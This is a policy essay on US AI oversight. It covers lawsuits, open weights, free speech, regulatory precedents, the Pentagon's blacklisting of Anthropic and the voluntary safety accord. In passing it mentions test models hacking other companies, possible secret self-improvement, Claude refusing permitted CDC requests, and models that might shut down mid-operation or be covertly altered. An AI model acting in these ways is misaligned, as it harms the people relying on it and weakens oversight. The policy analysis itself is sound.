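The plaintiffs first have to show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. This argument could succeed because the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to respond to an unfair practice.

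It will be harder to show that the companies are breaking a rule. The hacking statutes are a poor fit because they mostly depend on intent, and no statute forbids companies from building superintelligence. A judge would have to find that developing it is itself unfair or a nuisance because of what might follow, and courts are usually reluctant to ban an activity over harm that hasn't happened yet.

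The remedy is the weakest part of the case. A judge who ordered a halt would soon have to make a regulator's decisions about which models count as new, what evidence of safety would be enough to restart work, and who should check it. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court held that judges may decline a case under this law if the remedy would make them do an agency's job. The AI companies will presumably ask the court to decline this case for the same reason.

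A public nuisance claim can succeed against a whole industry, but slowly. Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, other California cities and counties joined, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. If a case filed against AI companies in 2026 took as long, it would end in 2045.

Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked the judge to bar new models without outside oversight. The state attorney general believes the company can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Eight more states sued in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more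 safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed, but OpenAI had other reasons to pause after a summer of incidents. No court had ruled on Florida's request or on the nonprofits' case by mid-November.

Either result in the San Francisco case would be awkward for opponents of a new regulator. If the nonprofits win, a single judge will have imposed a far heavier restriction than anything in the SAFE AI Act, without technical staff or a vote in Congress. If they lose because the judge decides the problem needs an agency, the ruling would support creating one. A suit for damages by a company that an AI agent had hacked would be a fairer test of Thierer's position. Existing law might handle that suit well and compensate the victim, but it wouldn't let anyone examine the next model before release.

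### Resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason to avoid controlling models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations adapt slowly. A hospital, for example, runs trials, retrains staff and considers the risk of lawsuits before it relies on a new system. If AI spreads at that pace, society will have time to notice problems and correct them.

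Narayanan and Kapoor favour dealing with dangerous uses of AI through resilience, which means building defences that limit the damage whatever model an attacker uses. They prefer this to nonproliferation, which limits who may build or obtain powerful models, because a model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email could come from a salesman or from a thief who plans to send it to a bank's customers. The email provider is better placed to stop the thief, because it can see that the same message is going to 40,000 strangers with a link to a fake website.

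They also think nonproliferation will get harder to enforce as the cost of building a given model falls. In the meantime, the policy would leave powerful AI with a few companies, so one theft or one bad decision could affect everyone. A country that relied on keeping models out of the wrong hands would be badly prepared when one got out.

In practice, resilience means repairing software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and giving defenders good AI tools early. The June order's clearinghouse for software flaws fits this approach. So does replacing vulnerable encryption, the main remedy for the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December. New encryption protects a bank from every model that finds the same weakness, including one from a developer that no American regulator can reach.

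But the cryptography case also shows that resilience depends on information. Banks could start replacing their encryption only because the companies had chosen to report the problem. Defenders also work at different speeds. A large bank can repair a flaw in days, while a small hospital may be running software that its supplier stopped updating years ago. Hurried repairs are risky too. Business Standard linked technology outages in the United States in November to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. Biological defences are much slower than software repairs, because protection against a new virus can't be sent to everyone like a software update.

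Narayanan and Kapoor accept some AI rules, and their essay favours policies that produce evidence about AI, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Later in 2025 they clarified that by "normal" they didn't mean that AI would be unimportant or predictable. That November they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project. The two sides still disagreed about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, but they agreed that AI which could do everything humans can wouldn't be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in 2027. They also agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are worthwhile, and that governments should watch for a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company.

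Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, the best-known academic one, is mainly an argument against licensing. It is compatible with giving officials the power to see what developers are doing, and perhaps some power to test models. It also depends on society having time to adapt, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed is a reason to worry that it may not. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that faster research doesn't make hospitals adopt AI any faster, which is true, but a criminal gang can adopt a new model the day it comes out because it doesn't have to go through a formal purchasing process.

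### Compliance costs and small developers

Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If an auditor, a safety team and legal advice cost a developer $10 million a year, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 20 per cent for one earning $50 million. European privacy law seems to have had this effect. In a 2023 study, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 per cent after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The market also became about 17 per cent more concentrated, as websites dropped small suppliers and kept Google. Another group of economists found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

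That law covers small companies as well as large ones, so it is a warning against rules without exemptions. The July FRONTIER Act exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on AI over three years. That threshold averages about $333 million a year, so the same $10 million would be at most about 3 per cent of a covered developer's annual AI budget, a noticeable but hardly ruinous expense.

Exempting small companies leaves two problems. A growing company may avoid crossing the threshold or sell itself to a larger one that already has the lawyers to comply. Customers or investors may also start to demand the same audits from exempt companies, which would then have to pay for them. Congress could reduce both effects by phasing in duties as companies grow past the threshold. The objection is still a good reason to keep the rules few and cheap to follow, but it isn't a reason to exempt the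 half-dozen richest developers.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of it. Anyone can then run the model privately, study it, or retrain it for a language or an industry that large companies ignore. A rule that holds developers responsible for whatever their models do later could stop them from publishing weights, even if the rule never mentions the practice.

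The SAFE AI Act draft of December 2026 could discourage companies from releasing open-weight models in two ways. If one of its safety standards requires safeguards to keep working after strangers have altered the model, no open-weight developer can currently meet it. The draft also imposes liability for models' unintended actions. A company that runs its own model can watch for such actions and stop them, but one that published the weights two years ago can't, and may not know who is using the model. Lawyers would probably advise a company facing that liability not to publish. The sponsors' announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, but it doesn't mention open weights.

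This objection has divided the industry, and the Trump administration had unexpectedly considered limits on open-weight models because of Chinese competition. In July, Mike Masnick described on the technology blog Techdirt an open letter that Nvidia organised against such limits. OpenAI and Google didn't sign at first but did so within days, leaving Anthropic as the main holdout. Anthropic denied wanting a ban, and Masnick replied that it wanted to ban everything that makes the models good. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so it would lose nothing from strict rules, and its advice here deserves extra suspicion.

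Congress could answer much of the objection without exempting open-weight models. It could limit the developer's liability to faults present at release, and make whoever altered the model responsible for the alterations. It could also require testing before release for the most capable models but not for the thousands of smaller ones. But a developer can't take back published weights, so if a model can help someone make a pathogen, testing it before release matters more than it would for a model the developer can switch off. Supporters of oversight should admit that a good testing rule would sometimes stop a developer from publishing weights.

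### Free speech and prior restraint

Opponents of licensing argue that a model's weights are a publication, so a rule requiring approval before release is an unconstitutional prior restraint. A prior restraint is a government order that forbids someone to publish something, rather than penalizing them afterwards. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

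Courts have partly accepted this argument for computer code. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), an appeals panel struck down a licensing rule for encryption software as a prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the government may regulate what code does, even if the code also expresses something.

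Model weights look more like the DVD program. They are billions of numbers that no person can read, and a safety regulator cares about what happens when someone runs them. The law on AI output is also unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. The free-speech argument is weaker still for a model the developer keeps on its own servers, because blocking it resembles closing a service more than banning a book.

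If courts treat publishing weights as speech, whether each bill survives will depend on its details. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed licensing only if the censor decides quickly, bears the burden of proof and promptly faces court review. Schiff's MONITOR Act looks the most vulnerable to a challenge, because it bars release until the regulator approves. The July FRONTIER Act is safer because the government has to act first and developers can bring constitutional challenges immediately.

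Even a reporting duty carries some legal risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. Congress can lower that risk by requiring developers to report facts, such as test results and incidents, but not their opinions on controversial subjects.

### The record of nuclear, drug and aviation regulation

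Nuclear power is the example that opponents of licensing cite most. According to an executive order that Trump signed in May 2025, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, but only two of the reactors it has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Those two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. A newer company, NuScale, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing an application to certify a small reactor. The regulator took about six years to certify it.

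Regulation explains only part of this. In a 2020 study of five decades of American reactor costs, the engineer Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" factors such as supervising labour caused more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy the regulator, so the study doesn't rule out regulation as a partial cause. But NuScale's first project was cancelled in 2023, after the regulator had certified the design, because the expected price of its electricity had risen too far. Still, nuclear regulation shows that an agency can become so cautious that almost nobody uses the technology, particularly if the agency is blamed for accidents and gets no credit for new power stations.

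Drug licensing has a more mixed record. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a drug works before they sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half after the law passed. The median cost of developing a drug is $985 million, including failures, according to a 2020 study in the medical journal JAMA. Patients can wait a decade for a trial to finish. But the law came after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Very few were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

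Much of the delay in drug approval was fixable. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. An AI regulator would have an easier job in one respect, since evaluators can test a model in weeks without waiting for patient outcomes. But a 14-month delay would still be far too long for a model that its developer plans to replace in six months.

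Aviation is the best evidence for the other side. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight, worldwide, fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Certification contributed to this, along with better engines, radar and pilot training. Regulators also forced airlines to learn from each other's crashes, and the industry still grew enormously. But certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years, which airlines can accept because they fly the same aircraft for decades.

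Small aircraft fared much worse, and lawsuits were a large part of the reason. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 light aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. They blamed the cost of defending claims over crashes, some involving planes decades old, and Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. If courts took the place of an AI regulator, developers would probably complain about the courts as well.

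## The defence and national-security case against outside oversight

Defence officials oppose outside oversight because they fear it would slow the armed forces down, expose secrets and let outsiders interfere in military decisions. Compliance costs hardly figure in their objections. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, have made the clearest recent statements of this position, many of them directed at a single supplier, Anthropic. Michael's views also matter outside the Pentagon because he is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

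A good objection to letting outsiders supervise the military's own use of AI is often a poor objection to testing commercial models before release.

### Speed

Hegseth argued for speed in an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, issued on 9 January. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Under the strategy, new models should reach the troops within 30 days of their public release, and a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Officials must also remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Michael says that "speed defines victory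 in the AI era".

Delay can get people killed in a war. If an enemy learns to jam a drone and the new software needs three weeks of outside approval, soldiers go without the drone for three weeks, and an enemy that skips such reviews has the advantage during that time. But a faulty model can also kill people, and Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk.

The argument is weaker against testing commercial models. A test before public release would delay the start of Hegseth's 30 days, but Congress could let the military use a model while civilian testing continues. Similarly, the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos in April, while Anthropic was still keeping it from the public, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

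### Secrecy

The government's argument about secrecy is older than AI. After an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force replied that it couldn't hand the report over "without seriously hampering national security", and the Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The report became public about 50 years later. It described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment on board.

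Officials have better grounds for hiding the weaknesses of a military AI model. If an auditor found that a targeting model couldn't recognise tanks under a certain kind of netting, an enemy who read the audit could use that netting to hide its tanks. That is a reason to show such findings only to people with security clearances, but those people could include auditors from outside the Pentagon.

Testing a developer puts fewer military secrets at risk, because the developer may not have many. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon types into Claude or read the risk scores that the government version of the model records, so an evaluator in Anthropic's offices would learn very little about military operations.

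### The chain of command

In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth added that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Both were responding to a company, but a civilian regulator would raise a similar problem. If a Commerce Department official could veto an air strike, commanders wouldn't know whose orders to follow, and voters wouldn't know whom to blame when something went wrong.

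This is a good reason to keep a regulator away from individual operations, but it doesn't make the president the only person who can set limits. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and Congress uses it. In 2015, for example, it restricted government interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual, and a president can't remove that limit by issuing an order.

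The objection is a very weak argument against testing commercial products. The Air Force's KC-46 tanker is based on the Boeing 767, an airliner certified by the FAA, but that certification gave the FAA no authority over how the Air Force uses its tankers.

### Existing law

Michael wrote in a memo on 2 March that Anthropic wanted terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". In earlier negotiations, he had asked the company to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". American forces must already follow the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians, and the Pentagon's lawyers review new weapons. These duties apply equally when soldiers use AI.

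But some of the existing safeguards are Pentagon policy. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, for instance, is a directive that the department can rewrite. Hegseth's strategy ordered officials to bring existing AI policy into line with his own, and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Making internal rules easier to waive weakens the argument that Congress doesn't need to act because those rules exist.

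Amodei warned Michael that existing surveillance law doesn't deal with the new kinds of domestic surveillance that AI makes possible. The government can lawfully buy much personal data. In 2024, Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which the NSA confirmed that it bought some Americans' internet records without a warrant. Human analysts could never read everything that data brokers sell about 300 million people, but an AI model might be able to. Using AI this way could come close to mass surveillance, even if every purchase were legal.

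None of this is an argument against testing developers, because the law of war doesn't require OpenAI to protect its model weights or to stop a test model from hacking another company.

### Suppliers and the "any lawful use" policy

Finally, the Pentagon objects to private suppliers deciding which lawful missions their products may be used for. Hegseth's January strategy gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under the strategy, the Pentagon must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". When Anthropic refused these terms, Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

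The objection to private control is persuasive, because nobody elected Amodei and a different chief executive might ban a mission that most Americans support. But it doesn't apply to a public regulator, and may even support having one. If technology executives shouldn't decide how the military uses a model, they probably shouldn't be the only people who decide whether it is safe to release to the public.

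### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The Pentagon didn't seem worried by the limits, and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

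The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that, if used for mass surveillance, it could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

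Michael's best evidence comes from a negotiating meeting on 4 December. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions. He later said Anthropic was claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain". If his account is accurate, it was a terrible proposal, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. The judge who later reviewed the case in San Francisco found no evidence that Anthropic had sought operational restrictions beyond its usage policy.

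On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential. On 26 February, Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

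At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Formal notice arrived on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here".

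Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article. But the military couldn't remove Claude quickly. The article reports that Claude was so deeply integrated into classified systems that Central Command still relied on it during the strikes on Iran in March.

### OpenAI's contract

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but its published terms also addressed surveillance and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

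Much of this protection depends on rules the government writes. OpenAI maintained that its contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in Pentagon policy wouldn't loosen the limits, but a court might read the contract differently. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater".

OpenAI also kept control of its own safety software and planned to run its models in the cloud, with security-cleared employees involved. That seems to have given OpenAI more practical ability to interfere with a military task than Anthropic had. If the Pentagon's main worry was that a supplier might switch off a model during a battle, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more.

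### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges to one of the laws must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Defence procurement law | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the sabotage | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
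| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 2–1, 25 September |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Position in November | Struck down | In force, with a request for rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo supports that finding, since he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black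 box" AI model. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation during the case. The judges compared "financial harm to a single private company" with the military's need for AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

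In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. This is the Pentagon's strongest point, because a company can restrict a model's use without remote access if it has trained the model to refuse. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

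The incidents behind that fear are less dramatic. In one well-documented set of refusals, Claude turned down requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. In the San Francisco case, Michael said his concern about such an operation came from a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

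The two laws differ enough to explain part of the disagreement. A domestic supplier fits the term "any person" much more easily than "an adversary". But the 2018 law also describes the risk as sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation, and openly refusing a contract term doesn't sound much like any of these. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to different threats. Lawfare seems about right that the government had a real concern about Claude's reliability as a product, but that the designation went further than the law allows.

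The ruling also gives other suppliers reason to be nervous. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

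In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That record gives the prediction some support, but appeals courts turn down most such requests, and this one was still pending in November.

### Who should set the limits

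Hegseth is right that a company shouldn't set the country's policy on surveillance or autonomous weapons through its terms of service, and Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But Amodei is right that requiring uses to be "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is out of date and the Pentagon's own lawyers usually interpret it first.

Anthropic's two prohibitions also rest on different kinds of argument. One depends on whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer. That is a technical question that testing can help settle, and Anthropic has useful knowledge because it built the model, though the answer may change with the next one. The other depends on whether the government should be able to monitor most Americans, a political question that better software won't settle and that Anthropic's engineers have no more right to decide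 than anyone else.

Some people therefore conclude that Congress should decide. For three months, one of the most important questions about AI and civil liberties depended on emails between Amodei and Michael. The courts then ruled on whether Hegseth could punish Anthropic, but didn't decide whether the United States should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. A law on either use would bind every supplier and administration until Congress changed it. A supplier would no longer have to choose between its principles and its contract, and the Pentagon wouldn't have to check each company's terms before planning an operation.

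The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar argument about the government's power to restrict models. It recommends that Congress prohibit the most harmful uses of AI, and require disclosure and court review when a president restricts a model. Congress might do this badly or not at all, and until it acts, the Pentagon's interpretation of existing law will usually prevail. But Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy, every year, so it has a regular chance to add limits on military AI and correct the ones that don't work.

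The Pentagon's case against Anthropic also supports the argument for independent testing. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and the government argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. If that is a serious danger, it applies to every supplier, including those the Pentagon still uses. Blacklisting Anthropic doesn't reduce the risk from the others, but independent testing might catch a hidden change in any supplier's model.

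### Defence systems in the bills

The main duties in the FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR bills fall on AI developers and don't restrict which targets commanders may attack. So the Pentagon's objections about the chain of command and the law of war mostly don't apply to these bills. The objection about speed is more relevant, because a rule that keeps a model from the public could also keep it from the military unless Congress provides for early access.

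The July FRONTIER Act also wouldn't clearly prevent another dispute like Anthropic's. Its limit on the rest of the executive branch covers only restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk. Hegseth acted on a supposed supply-chain risk, so a future defence secretary could argue that the limit doesn't apply.

Two existing laws include a defence exemption. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The European exemption is easier to justify because it depends on what the system is for. Under California's approach, the Pentagon and a developer might be able to avoid a safety duty by signing a contract that conflicts with it.

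A federal exemption could use the existing legal definition of a national security system, which covers systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. Congress would also need to separate the military system from the commercial model inside it. Suppose a developer sells the same model to the Air Force and to 10,000 businesses. The Air Force has good reason to keep its targeting software and mission data away from a civilian regulator, but its purchase shouldn't exempt the commercial model from testing.

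## Whether voluntary commitments are enough

A law on testing commercial models is worth passing only if the companies won't do enough on their own. Opponents point out that the leading developers already test their models, report accidents and sometimes hold a model back, although no federal law requires it. Supporters reply that companies rewrite their safety promises when keeping them becomes difficult. Both sides can cite decisions from 2025 and 2026, often by the same company.

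In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the Biden administration that they would let independent experts do some of their security testing. O'Brien and Miller reported for AP that the pledges didn't specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the signatories, by then 16 companies, on what each had disclosed about keeping its commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was about 50 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. Some of them may protect their weights well without disclosing how, but outsiders could not tell which.

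### The September accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. News reports give it two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

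1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and to keep it from breaking into other people's systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee this work and receive the auditors' reports.

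Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, but the accord has no equivalent of a bank's government supervisor. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the administration announced no means of enforcement. "Morally binding" was Trump's phrase. The accord does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

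The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly had the idea and circulated the draft. Meta opposes any review before release, which may help explain why the accord doesn't include one. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing, or had already promised to do, some of what they agreed to.

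The accord had no dates until the companies met the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Commitment | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 | No date yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place | Controls fully in use |
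| Internal team | Form the team | — | — |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | — | Finishing an audit |
| Board committee | — | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | — |

A company that misses a date faces no penalty. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the White House described the commitments as steps the companies "will aim" to take, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls must cover. Each company must also hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. Because the company writes those standards itself, an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed.

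Still, the accord improves on the 2023 pledges, because anyone can check on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. It also includes an outside audit, which California's legislators considered and dropped. The testing framework under the June executive order is harder to judge because the administration kept it confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

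### Changes to the companies' own rules

Since 2023, the main AI developers have published frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google later made some of their promises depend on what their competitors do.

Anthropic made the biggest change. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In version 3, published in February 2026, it no longer promises to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. The company has kept revising the policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic can change these thresholds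 without outside approval, though the new ones aren't necessarily weaker.

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The company also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, saying its usage rules were a better way to handle it.

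Google added a similar condition to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It said that some precautions do little good unless every leading developer takes them, so it might not take them unless others did. Protecting model weights is one example, because a spy who can't steal Google's model may steal an equally capable one from another developer. That September, Google made the framework stricter in one respect by adding harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list five months earlier.

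Companies have also avoided commitments by interpreting them narrowly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, explaining that the release was experimental. The next month, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both explanations were defensible, but each company decided for itself whether its commitment applied.

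The three companies may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but if a company's promise lapses when a competitor behaves badly, the public loses that protection when it most needs it.

### Models that companies held back

Companies have also made expensive decisions in favour of safety. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological weapons before it had established that the model needed them. That July, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests, because it couldn't take the weights back once they were released. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, and in June it still limited access to selected partners, though Fortune reported that it had just added another 150 organisations. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September. The next day, Sam Altman said that pacing progress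 "includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber and colleagues. In November, Anthropic decided to postpone its next training run.

Dario Amodei emphasized this record in October, after the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine ways in which Anthropic had fallen short. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defended the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the other items better. He also listed commercially costly decisions Anthropic had made, including the Mythos delay, strict biological safeguards and support for SB 53, but acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each.

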